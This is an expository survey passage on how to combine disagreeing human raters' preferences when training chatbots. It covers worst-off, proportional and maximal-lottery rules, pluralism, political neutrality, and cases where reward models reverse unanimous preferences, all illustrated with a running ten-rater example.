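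Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a model trained on one reward falls short of a model made for a particular group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. With only two groups, ε is the same for both, so for the ten raters the minimum shortfall is about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as large for the three as for the seven. They call this an impossibility result, which sounds worse than it is. If the groups want different things, any single chatbot will fall short of a tailor-made one for somebody, and the developer can only change who bears the shortfall.

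Suppose the ten raters must choose one value for the chatbot to put first when its values conflict, and each rater benefits by the weight they give to that value. (This treats one rater's 0.3 as worth the same as another's, which is disputed.)

| Rule | Value put first | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Candour | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Kindness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
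| Lottery in proportion to numbers | Candour 70% of the time, autonomy 30% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Protection has a price. The ten raters' benefits add up to 4.5 under candour, 3.9 under the lottery and 3.0 under kindness.

### Serving the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF turns the worst-off rule into a training method. It first sorts raters into groups by a procedure similar to Dawid and Skene's: guess the groups, fit a reward model to each, reassign raters to the model that predicts them best, and repeat. It then trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group score:

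maximise over π: min over groups g of [average r_g(responses from π)] − β × (distance from the original model)

Here π is the chatbot's way of responding, r_g is group g's reward model, and β sets the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Because a chatbot can vary its responses, this rule need not select kindness. If the chatbot prioritised candour in half its replies and autonomy in the other half, every rater would get 0.35 on average, more than the 0.30 from kindness. But each reply would leave one camp with 0.10, so it would be hard to call any of them a compromise.

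Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to illustrate the problem. The majority wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short text and hardly cared about tone. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored length. This is a favourable case for the worst-off rule, because a short, positive review would please everyone. The raters who disagree about candour and autonomy have no similar option that would please them all.

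The method is also awkward to run because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and training several reward models is expensive (*MPO*, 2025).

Later work looks for something between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, build on a formula that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

score = (1/α) × log(average of e^(α × r))

The average runs over the people or groups, and r is what each one gets. As α approaches 0, the score becomes the ordinary average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest individual score. For the ten raters, candour's score falls from 0.45 at α = 0 to 0.31 at −5 and 0.28 at −6. Kindness stays at 0.30 throughout, so it overtakes candour at about −5.2. The developer can't determine from the raters' answers whether −5 or −6 is the right number.

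APPA keeps a running score of how well the chatbot serves each group and gives more weight to groups with low scores, rather than fixing one number in advance. A group with a score of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.8. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method goes back to a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues tested it on opinion surveys from many countries and from US demographic groups, using three small models. It raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On the international survey, it also gave that group a higher score than the strict worst-off rule did, probably because the strict rule discards what the model could learn from the other groups' rewards. But on one US task, the smallest model had a higher average under the strict rule, 0.82 against 0.78. All the questions were multiple-choice, and another model predicted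 each group's "correct" answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

### Deciding who counts as a group

A worst-off rule can give a group of three as much protection as a group of three hundred, so the result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. APPA takes the groups as given. The US groups include Protestants, men, Southerners, white people and Republicans. One person can belong to all five, and someone whose identity isn't on the list gets no separate protection. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if each component has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two components can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind.

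Inferring groups from the ratings, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids the need to list them in advance. But if a view has too few supporters to form its own group, the method puts them in a group with a different view, and theirs is lost.

The developer could treat each person as a separate group, but that gives a great deal of power to whoever is hardest to please. Suppose an eleventh rater gives autonomy 0.95, candour 0.03 and kindness 0.02. The lowest individual score is then 0.10 for autonomy, 0.03 for candour and 0.02 for kindness, so autonomy wins because of one person. A rater who understood the rule could get this result by exaggerating.

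Averaging within groups makes exaggeration less effective, but it can hurt minorities within the minority. Suppose one of the three dissenters gives candour 0.3, kindness 0.1 and autonomy 0.6. The group's averages are then 0.17 for candour and 0.23 for kindness, so the rule still chooses kindness for the group. That member gets 0.1, but would have had 0.3 from candour if the majority had won. Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but the developer would have less data on what each group wants.

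### Shares in proportion to numbers

Proportional rules avoid comparing one group's score with another's. The simplest, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and follows that rater's first choice. With the ten raters, this gives the 70/30 lottery. The three dissenters get 0.25 on average, slightly less than they would get from kindness, but the seven keep much more.

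A developer who has only pairwise comparisons cannot run this lottery, because comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each option first. The ten raters' votes (seven to three for candour over kindness, and for either of them over autonomy) could equally come from a quite different panel:

- four raters who rank candour, kindness, autonomy
- three who rank candour, autonomy, kindness
- three who rank kindness, autonomy, candour

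On that panel, three people put kindness first and nobody puts autonomy first.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work around this with an upper limit on each option's first-choice share:

1. Find each option's worst result in the pairwise votes, and call it u. Anyone who ranks an option first will vote for it every time, so its share of first choices cannot exceed u.
2. Divide each u by the sum of all of them. The result is how often the chatbot should choose that option.

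For the ten raters, u is 0.7 for candour, 0.3 for kindness and 0.3 for autonomy. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, means the chatbot puts candour first 54% of the time and each of the others 23% of the time. The seven raters get 0.42 on average and the other three get 0.26. Kindness receives a share even though nobody ranked it first, because the votes are also consistent with three people having done so.

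Kim and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties. Two are standard: moving an option up people's rankings never makes the chatbot choose it less often, and the rule respects unanimous preferences. The other two are new:

- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every option gets at least a certain fraction of its first-choice share. Here the fraction is 1/1.3, or 77%.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group with share w cannot lift its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by lying. For the three dissenters this general limit is 65%, but a tighter formula gives 30%.

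The dissenters could reach 30% by pretending to prefer candour to kindness, which would remove kindness from the lottery. But their average benefit would then fall from 0.26 to 0.25.

No rule can guarantee these shares and also always choose an option that beats every rival by majority vote. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves gradually from proportional shares towards majority rule. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendation to a random film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being recommended. For the fully proportional version, that figure was 60%, but every film's chance of being recommended was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first.

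The gains were smaller with a language model. On ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of groups with different levels of expertise, the guaranteed fraction was 14% for the proportional version and 13% for a standard training method. On preferences about style, the fractions were 50% and 38%. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to noise in how GPT-4.1 classified the responses. These results support the theory, but they don't yet show that a developer could rely on it.

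Like Borda scoring, the rule has a problem with near-duplicates. Among the three replies to the novelist, it gives the blunt one 70% and the tactful one 30%, which matches the raters' first choices. If a paraphrase of the blunt reply is added and raters split evenly between the two versions, each blunt version has a u of 0.5, so together they get 77% and the tactful reply falls to 23%. With three blunt versions, the tactful reply falls to 17%. A chatbot that produces many wordings of the popular answer would therefore shrink the minority's share.

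Exact proportionality also gives harmful views their share. If three raters in a hundred wanted the chatbot to mock the novelist, then under random dictatorship it would mock 3% of novelists. A developer can exclude such options before running the lottery, but then has to decide what counts as harmful, and could exclude views that are merely unpopular.

### Why a maximal lottery favours the majority here

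A maximal lottery also chooses at random, but for a different purpose. Majorities can go round in a circle, with candour beating kindness, kindness beating autonomy and autonomy beating candour, even though every rater is consistent. No option then deserves to win outright. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set can beat on average. As Halpern and colleagues define it, if M(y, y′) is the share of raters who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y, the lottery p must satisfy

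average of M(y, y′) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and y′ drawn from any other lottery q

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole chatbot. A model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot by having it compete against versions of itself. Training aims for an equilibrium, a way of responding that no alternative would beat more than half the time. The method doesn't need to give each response a single score, so it still works when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also has a strong worst-case guarantee on total benefit.

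Maximal lotteries do not help the three dissenters. Candour beats both kindness and autonomy by seven votes to three, a margin of 0.4. Against candour, the 70/30 lottery ties when it draws candour and loses by 0.4 when it draws autonomy, for an average of −0.12, so it is not a maximal lottery. The only maximal lottery always puts candour first, which gives the dissenters 0.10, the same as choosing the highest average.

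Even when a maximal lottery mixes options, its probabilities don't necessarily match the sizes of the groups. Suppose four raters rank candour over kindness over autonomy, three rank kindness over autonomy over candour, and three rank autonomy over candour over kindness. Majorities then prefer candour to kindness, kindness to autonomy, and autonomy to candour. The lottery gives candour 40%, kindness 20% and autonomy 40%, although kindness and autonomy are each the first choice of three raters.

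In practice, a chatbot trained this way would still occasionally put autonomy first, because training usually penalizes drifting from the original model. How often it did so would depend on the original model's tendencies and the strength of the penalty, and neither guarantees the dissenters their share.

### Keeping several rankings

Instead of running a lottery over single options, a developer could train several reward models that each represent a complete set of priorities. These models could vote on responses or take turns. Training one for every rater would cost too much, so the developer has to reduce many views to a few. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to reduce n raters' rankings to k rankings while representing the raters' views proportionally.

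Their basic idea is that with n raters and k rankings, a group of at least n/k raters is guaranteed one ranking. With ten raters and three rankings, a group needs four members (10/3, rounded up), so the three dissenters are guaranteed nothing. With four rankings, a group needs only three (10/4, rounded up), so the dissenters are guaranteed one. A developer who trains three models instead of four to save money would remove that guarantee, perhaps without noticing.

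There are several ways to say what a group has earned:

- **Positional proportionality.** If enough raters place an option in their top two, for example, enough of the final rankings must do so as well.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions.** If enough raters have the same options at the top, in any order, enough of the final rankings must have those options at the top.
- **Pairwise proportionality.** If enough raters prefer one option to another, enough of the final rankings must agree.

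Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that a developer can always achieve positional proportionality, and can always achieve proportionality for solid coalitions. The proof for coalitions treats a ranking as a route that passes through the rater's favourite, then their top two, then their top three, and so on. Each rater sends k/n of a unit along their route. With four final rankings, each of the ten raters sends 0.4, so 1.2 units pass through "autonomy first". A standard theorem about network flows guarantees that the fractions can be replaced with four whole units while keeping at least the rounded-down amount at every point. Each whole unit's route gives one final ranking, so at least one of the four puts autonomy first.

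For any number of final rankings k of at least 2 and any number of raters n of at least k + 2, some sets of raters' rankings make pairwise proportionality impossible. Such failures may be rare, though. The paper's example with four raters and two final rankings uses 24 options, and a computer search found no failure with seven or fewer.

A developer can also meet all three standards at once when raters' preferences follow some common patterns. One is single-peaked preferences, in which the options lie along a line and each rater likes options less the further they are from the rater's favourite. The ten raters fit this pattern if the line runs from candour through kindness to autonomy.

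These guarantees require complete rankings, which few raters provide. It is also unclear how to turn each final ranking into a reward model that can score new responses. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes an alternative that needs only pairwise votes. The developer fits a small set of reward models so that their combined choices match the raters' splits, without having to sort raters into groups first. If 70% of raters prefer the blunt reply, models with about 70% of the weight should prefer it too.

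### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A developer who has preserved several views still has to decide what users will see. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. The developer could find these answers by surveying people and setting a minimum level of support. A high minimum would exclude small minorities, while a low one could make a fringe view look like a serious alternative. Stating how much support each answer has would help, but language models are not good at this.

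Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both kinds of error. Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in the response, and validity is the share of views in the response that people hold. If people hold three views and a response presents two of them plus one that nobody holds, both figures are 2/3. In the studies Wu and Bodhwani classified, researchers tested Overton pluralism only against whole populations, so there is little evidence on whether Overton-pluralistic models cover the range of views within a minority.

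Describing several views also works better for opinions than for conduct. A reply to the novelist can explain why some people would keep the job and others would quit, but it cannot both say that the book is weak and spare the novelist's feelings by leaving that out.

A steerable model answers from a specified perspective, such as a religion, a political outlook or a value. The three dissenters could ask for a chatbot that puts autonomy first. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can produce stereotypes. A model told to speak for a group may change its answers to match a caricature, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the new answers are closer to what members of the group say.

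A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in some population do. This resembles the 70/30 lottery. It suits research that simulates surveys better than it suits advice, because the answer a user gets depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a chatbot with users around the world should match.

A model can score well overall and still lose a minority view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The model misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. In another example, two equally large groups choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and the model reverses the two figures. Its overall rate of 50% is correct, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

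### Separate models for everyone

If steering protects dissenters, a developer could extend it by giving every user a chatbot that follows that user's priorities. All ten raters would then get 0.60, which is better than any shared rule can do.

This solution has several limitations. The person asking about the novel is not one of the ten raters, and might prefer flattery to anything the raters would recommend. Some requests also affect other people, who have no say in the user's settings. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing beliefs, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it. Wu and Bodhwani add that accurately predicting one person's preferences doesn't represent the disagreement in a population.

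The concern about information is strongest in politics. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that one source everybody trusts is better than hostile groups each trusting their own. They consider it a public good to have some AI systems that people on all sides use, though they don't want every system to be neutral.

### Equal approval

An alternative is to look for a response that both opposing sides can accept. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, called this "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the response fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides.

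The 2026 paper turns this into a precise rule. The two sides' approval of a response is scored from 0 to 1, as s₁ and s₂. The rule first removes any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then picks the remaining response with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. If the raters' weights stand in for approval, the gap is 0.5 for candour, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for kindness, so the rule picks kindness, as the worst-off rule does.

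The two rules can select different responses when there are only a few to choose from. Suppose one response has 0.90 approval from one side and 0.70 from the other, while a second response has 0.65 and 0.71. The worst-off rule selects the first because its lowest approval is higher. Equal approval selects the second because its gap is smaller, although the first side loses 25 points and the other gains only one. Stray and colleagues found that other ways of measuring balance gave similar results on their data, so such cases may be uncommon.

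Their study covered 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and gun control. They collected politically charged and neutral questions from Reddit and had AI models answer them in several ways. Some answers took one side. Others, which they called balanced, gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue, then rated a response without knowing which model wrote it.

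People who disagreed strongly about an issue often agreed about what made a good answer. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Participants' approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. The ordinary answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, however, tended to please liberals more than conservatives.

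This approach handles some of the difficulties of grouping people better than a fixed list of demographics does. Sides depend on the issue, so two people can disagree about abortion but agree about immigration. But the researchers chose the question that defined the sides, and the method does not separately consider the approval of people who reject both positions or support one for unusual reasons.

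Equal approval also doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. That seems fair when a country is closely divided, but it would give a tiny faction as much influence as everyone else combined. Stray and colleagues say a developer could aim for approval in proportion to each side's size instead. They also limited the study to questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Without that limit, the rule could reward a chatbot for being vague about facts that one side dislikes.

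Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Measuring approval is one way to approximate neutrality, but it works best when a chatbot is explaining a dispute. If a user asks for help with something that one side considers wrong, the chatbot has to either help or refuse, and presenting each side's view doesn't settle which it should do.

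## Does unanimous agreement survive aggregation?

If all ten raters prefer one reply to another, there is no dissenting group to protect, and the combined result should surely rank the preferred reply higher. Every standard voting rule does this, as Halpern and colleagues point out, but pooled judgments and trained reward models sometimes do not.

### Two conditions called unanimity

AI researchers usually use "unanimity" to mean the Pareto property, which concerns the order of two options. Aczél and Saaty used the word for the identical-judgment condition, which concerns a single ratio and applies only when every rater gives the same number.

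The difference matters most when a decision has several criteria, because a rater's overall preference then depends on many separate judgments. A method can reproduce every ratio on which the raters exactly agree and still reverse an overall preference that they all share.

### How pooling reverses a shared preference

Forman and Peniwati built a small example of this. Three people compare options A1 and A2 on three equally important criteria. On each of the first two criteria, two people judge A2 twice as good and one judges A1 99 times as good, but it is a different person each time. On the last criterion, everyone judges A2 nine times as good. The top three rows of the table give the ratio of A1 to A2:

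| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 99 | 2.91 |
| Criterion 2 | 1/2 | 99 | 1/2 | 2.91 |
| Criterion 3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| A1's total, adding the criteria | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A1's total, multiplying the criteria | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.495 |

Saaty's method turns each ratio into a share (99 becomes 0.99, 1/2 becomes 0.33 and 1/9 becomes 0.10) and averages the shares across criteria. Everyone's average for A1 is below one half, so everyone prefers A2. (In one sentence of the paper, they all prefer A1, but the calculations show that this is a misprint.) Pooling the judgments first gives A1 a ratio of 2.91 on two criteria and an average share of 0.53, so the group prefers A1. The identical-judgment condition still holds, because the only ratio everyone agrees on, 1/9, is also the group's ratio.

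The reversal happens because a share can never exceed 1. If person 3 raises a judgment from 9 to 99, A1's share on that criterion in that person's own total rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, but the pooled ratio more than doubles. An extreme judgment therefore affects the group's result much more than it affects that person's own total.

Van Den Honert and Lootsma replied that the fault lies in the model of the group's decision. The usual method takes geometric means across people but arithmetic means across criteria. Barzilai and Lootsma (1994), in *Power Relations and Group Aggregation in the Multiplicative AHP and SMART*, had argued that the order of the steps should not affect the scores, and that only geometric means at every step ensure this. Their version multiplies the criteria together instead of adding them. In the bottom row of the table, persons 2 and 3 then prefer A1 by their own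 lights, so there was no unanimity to violate. (The group narrowly chooses A2, against the wishes of two of its three members.)

Using arithmetic means at both steps would also prevent the reversal, and would give A1 0.40. The example therefore shows that mixing the two means is dangerous, but not which mean is right. That depends on what persons 2 and 3 actually prefer. If person 2 would choose A2 when asked directly, a formula that ranks A1 higher for person 2 is wrong about that person's preference. A developer can check this by showing people their totals.

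### The ten raters' weights

The multiplicative version is also limited because Barzilai and Lootsma assume that the members have already agreed on the weights of the criteria, whereas the ten raters disagree about those weights.

Imagine that the chatbot drafts a plain reply and a soothing reply to the novelist. All ten raters agree that the plain reply is twice as candid and respects the user's autonomy twice as well, and that the soothing reply is four times as kind. For each of the seven, the plain reply's score is

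0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/5 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.527

The three raters who swap the weights on candour and autonomy also score the plain reply at 0.527, so all ten prefer it. But pooling their judgments about the values gives kindness a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.30. With the pooled weights, the plain reply scores 0.496, so the soothing reply wins although no rater prefers it.

Multiplying the criteria doesn't help, because each rater then puts the plain reply ahead by a factor of 1.07 and the pooled weights put it behind by about the same factor. Calculating each rater's priorities first and then taking their geometric mean doesn't help either, because it produces the same weights. Forman and Peniwati are right that both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of individual priorities have the Pareto property, but that guarantee covers only the items whose priorities the developer combines. To guarantee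 that unanimous preferences between replies survive, the developer has to combine the raters' scores for the replies, not their weights for the values. An arithmetic mean of the weights would also work here, because the raters agree on how well each reply serves each value.

The margins in this example are small, and such reversals probably affect mainly close calls. But all the judgments are well within Saaty's 1-to-9 scale, so reversals can occur without extreme answers like 99.

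Forman and Peniwati reply that the Pareto property is irrelevant to a group that has agreed to act as one. Their example is easier to accept if the extreme judgments reflect knowledge. Perhaps person 3 has found a serious flaw in A2 on the first criterion, and person 2 has found another on the second. Each person's total then leaves out something a colleague knows, and all three might switch to A1 if they talked. Pooling would give the same result without the conversation. But with the same arithmetic, anyone can gain influence by exaggerating, and the argument doesn't apply to people who speak for themselves. The ten raters have no hidden facts to share about the plain and soothing replies, so the pooled result is worse for all of them.

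### Why a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

With complete comparisons, a reward model that could set each response's score independently would preserve unanimous preferences, because it would rank responses by Borda score. Real reward models can reverse these preferences because their scores share parameters, so a change that corrects the scores for one pair of responses also alters the scores for other pairs.

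In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which each response is a list of numbers, called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with the weights chosen by training. Some real reward models are similar, in that a language model supplies the features and a final layer weights them. They proved that a broad family of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can produce a model that ranks two responses in the opposite order from every rater. This can happen even if every rater supplies a complete ranking, so missing data is not the cause.

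A small case based on their proof shows how. There are two features, bluntness and detail. Seven raters like bluntness and care six times as much about detail. The other three dislike bluntness and don't care about detail. All ten compare every pair of these four replies:

| Reply | Bluntness | Detail | Score for each of the seven | Score for each of the three | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
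| A | 2 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 1.04 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 7 | −1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.015 |

Everyone prefers D to C. The seven like its extra detail, and the three like that it is slightly less blunt. The weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.37 for bluntness and 0.30 for detail. Relative to C, reply D loses 0.018 for being less blunt and gains 0.003 for its detail, so it scores lower than C.

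Five of the six pairs divide the raters seven to three, and the model sets its two weights mainly to fit those, with no third weight to correct the order of C and D. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in general, every comparison pulls the model towards the right order and a suitable margin, and these pulls compete when parameters are shared. Comparisons between very different responses, or along common directions, affect the fit more, while a unanimous preference between two similar responses may have very little effect.

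Ge and colleagues' proof uses three responses on which two groups hold opposite views, plus a near-copy of each response. Moving the copies closer to the originals hardly changes the fit, but there is still a pair in which every rater strictly prefers one response and the model ranks the other higher.

The harm in such cases may be slight. C and D are almost the same reply, and the fitted model gives D a 49.6% chance of beating C. The theorem proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are common or large. Still, Halpern and colleagues warn that training a chatbot heavily against a reward model can turn small differences in reward into large differences in how often the chatbot gives each response.

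### Majority votes and unanimous pairs

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues proved that if a linear model learns only which response won each vote, no rule for choosing its weights can always respect unanimous preferences. Sometimes no set of weights reproduces all the majority results, so the model has to reverse at least one. It should reverse one on which the raters were divided, but the training data no longer include the vote margins needed to identify it.

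Their repair keeps a separate record of the unanimous pairs:

1. Rule out every set of weights that would reverse a unanimous preference.
2. Count how many rivals each response beats by majority vote.
3. Among the responses that some remaining set of weights can put first, put first the one with the most wins. Fill second place in the same way, and so on.

Ge and colleagues call this rule leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It also guarantees that a response ranked first by a majority of raters comes first in the combined ranking. For a dissenting group, this means the rule restores the order of pairs on which everyone agrees and otherwise follows the majority.

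The method requires knowing which pairs are unanimous and who wins each vote, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both by sampling. Sampling works well for majorities but poorly for unanimity, because a sample without dissenters doesn't show that the population has none. If opinion on a pair is evenly divided, five randomly chosen raters will all agree one time in sixteen.

### Larger models and better data

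In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that no fixed amount of flexibility in the reward model prevents these reversals, either for polynomials of a chosen degree or for neural networks with one hidden layer of a chosen width and a limit on the size of their parameters. For each such model, they constructed a set of responses, with only three raters and two features, on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference.

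For polynomials, Hollender and Kraiczy place the responses so that only one polynomial of the chosen degree can give all of them their best-fitting scores. They then add a near-copy of one response at a point where that polynomial ranks the two in the wrong order. Larger models require more responses, and a polynomial of degree 10 needs 112. For any fixed set of responses with complete comparisons, a sufficiently flexible polynomial could rank every unanimous pair correctly, but a developer who chooses the model before seeing the data has no such guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots.

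They also found that a model can reverse one of the preferences of a single, perfectly consistent rater if training limits the total size of the weights, so the reversal doesn't require disagreement between raters. The model uses its limited weight to separate responses that are far apart, and gets a small difference in another direction backwards. Disagreement has a similar effect even without an explicit limit, because training would heavily penalise large weights on every pair that divides the raters.

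Hollender and Kraiczy therefore looked at the direction and length of each comparison. The direction is the mix of features on which two responses differ, and the length is how much they differ. In the example above, A and C are about 2.2 apart and C and D about 0.05, so the loss is far more sensitive to the order of A and C than to the order of C and D. They proved that a linear model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss does have the Pareto property if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, and if at least two raters weigh the features differently. The guarantee extends to pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

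The proof uses the fact that, with evenly spread comparisons, turning the model's weights towards a rater's own weights always lowers the loss from that rater's answers. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, some turn would bring its weights closer to every rater's at once. That turn would lower the model's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder, because the responses a chatbot generates tend to differ in the same few ways. The developer may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy haven't yet worked out how many comparisons that would take. Even uniform directions aren't enough if the lengths vary with direction. The positive result also covers only linear models.

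### How often it happens

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as given and point out that leximax Copeland may return no result when no set of weights can satisfy every unanimous pair. Their algorithm instead adds an individual correction to each response's score and looks for the smallest total correction that puts all the unanimous pairs in the right order. It also enforces the majority results, dropping some if they form a cycle. They also note that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect number, which a small correction fixes.

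This always works for the responses in the data. But new responses have no correction, so only the linear part of the model is useful in practice, and it can still reverse preferences. A second version therefore adds a penalty for every pair that the linear part gets wrong or separates by too little.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 of these questions, for a total of 2,000 statements with 768 features each. The figures are averages for the linear part alone:

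| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Correction plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Standard training reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. That rate is low but not negligible, since the percentages imply that about a quarter of all the pairs were unanimous. The new methods did much better, but these figures come from the same comparisons the models were fitted to, so they don't show how well the methods would order new statements.

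The right-hand column matters more to a dissenter because it covers the pairs on which at least one of the five people disagreed with the majority. On those pairs, the new methods side with the majority about 98% of the time, compared with 77% for Bradley–Terry. Some of the Bradley–Terry reversals probably result from poor fit, not from giving weight to dissenters. But a developer who adopts the algorithm to protect unanimous preferences also gets a strict form of majority rule. The two sets of constraints are separate in the algorithm, so a developer who wanted only the Pareto property could leave out the majority constraints.

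### What the property is worth to dissenters

The Pareto property doesn't constrain the result for any pair on which even one rater disagrees. The ten raters split seven to three on every pair of values, so any order of candour, kindness and autonomy satisfies it. Majority voting has the property, and so does a rule that copies a single rater.

The unanimity rule also applies less often as the panel grows. If 95% of people prefer one response to another, five random raters will all choose it 77% of the time, but a hundred raters will do so only 0.6% of the time. In a large project, one careless click can remove the protection from a pair that everyone else agrees about. A developer could relax the standard and protect any preference that 95% of raters share, but the rule would then override the remaining 5%, who might be a dissenting group rather than a few careless raters.

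The property is still worth having because it rules out results that are worse for everyone. All ten raters prefer the tactful reply to the flattering one, and the three in the minority would gain nothing from a method that reversed this ranking for the sake of balance. Both camps would have rejected the soothing reply in the earlier example, even though it looked like a compromise between them.

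Hollender and Kraiczy suggest a use in which unanimity is more common. Some developers train models on a short list of written principles, and each principle can be treated as a voter. If one reply is more candid, kinder and more respectful of autonomy than another, it should get the higher reward. Raters who give all three values some weight would agree, whichever value they put first. This rule protects the dissenters as much as the majority, but it doesn't help when each reply is better on a different value, which is where the two groups disagree.

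### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Unanimous agreement may not deserve much weight. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. At least one side is mistaken, and its support for the war depends on that mistake.

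Raters can agree in the same way. Suppose all ten prefer a reply that urges the novelist to send the manuscript to literary agents at once. Seven expect the agents to reject it and hope this will persuade the novelist to keep the job. Three expect an agent to accept it and hope this will encourage the novelist to quit. Each group supports the reply because it expects the outcome the other group doesn't want. If the raters knew what the agents would do, one group would change its mind.

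Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a preference alone gives a group's decision-maker no reason to act on it. A preference may be only a taste, or may overlook something important. If everybody wants a bridge, for instance, they may not have considered how it will redirect trade. The decision-maker must therefore also consider people's reasons, and may use only reasons they actually hold. Mongin assumes these people are thoughtful and can explain themselves, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone being careless or irrational.

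Mongin's conclusion, that agreement without shared reasons has no normative standing, seems too strong for some cases. The ten raters preferred reply D to reply C for different reasons, but D is in fact both more detailed and less blunt. Both groups get what they want, and neither would change its mind on learning why the other agreed. The objection is much stronger when the reasons depend on incompatible beliefs about what will happen, as with the war and the literary agents. Mongin considers it especially powerful under uncertainty, where people can differ about both the likely outcomes and their value.

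It also matters whether the raters are advising or deciding. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens unanimously decide should be carried out. Citizens may vote the same way for different reasons, and he doubts that this seriously undermines the authority of the vote. Contractors who rate replies supply evidence about which reply is better, so a developer has good grounds to discount agreement that rests on a factual mistake. Participants in a public consultation that sets a chatbot's rules are more like voters. A developer who overruled them because their reasons differed would be claiming a great deal of power.

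In either case, the developer can test the agreement without overruling anyone. Asking the raters for their reasons would reveal that the ten expect opposite responses from the agents. The developer could also give all the raters the same information about how agents treat first novels, then ask again to see whether they still agree.

### When the reasons and the conclusion disagree

Once a developer has collected raters' reasons, it may seem natural to combine those instead of the final verdicts. The two can give opposite results. Suppose that the chatbot should tell the novelist outright that the book is weak only if the book is weak and the user wants an honest verdict. Ten raters consider both points:

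| | Is the book weak? | Does the user want an honest verdict? | Should the chatbot say so outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four raters | Yes | No | No |
| Three raters | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (7–3) | Yes (6–4) | No (7–3) |
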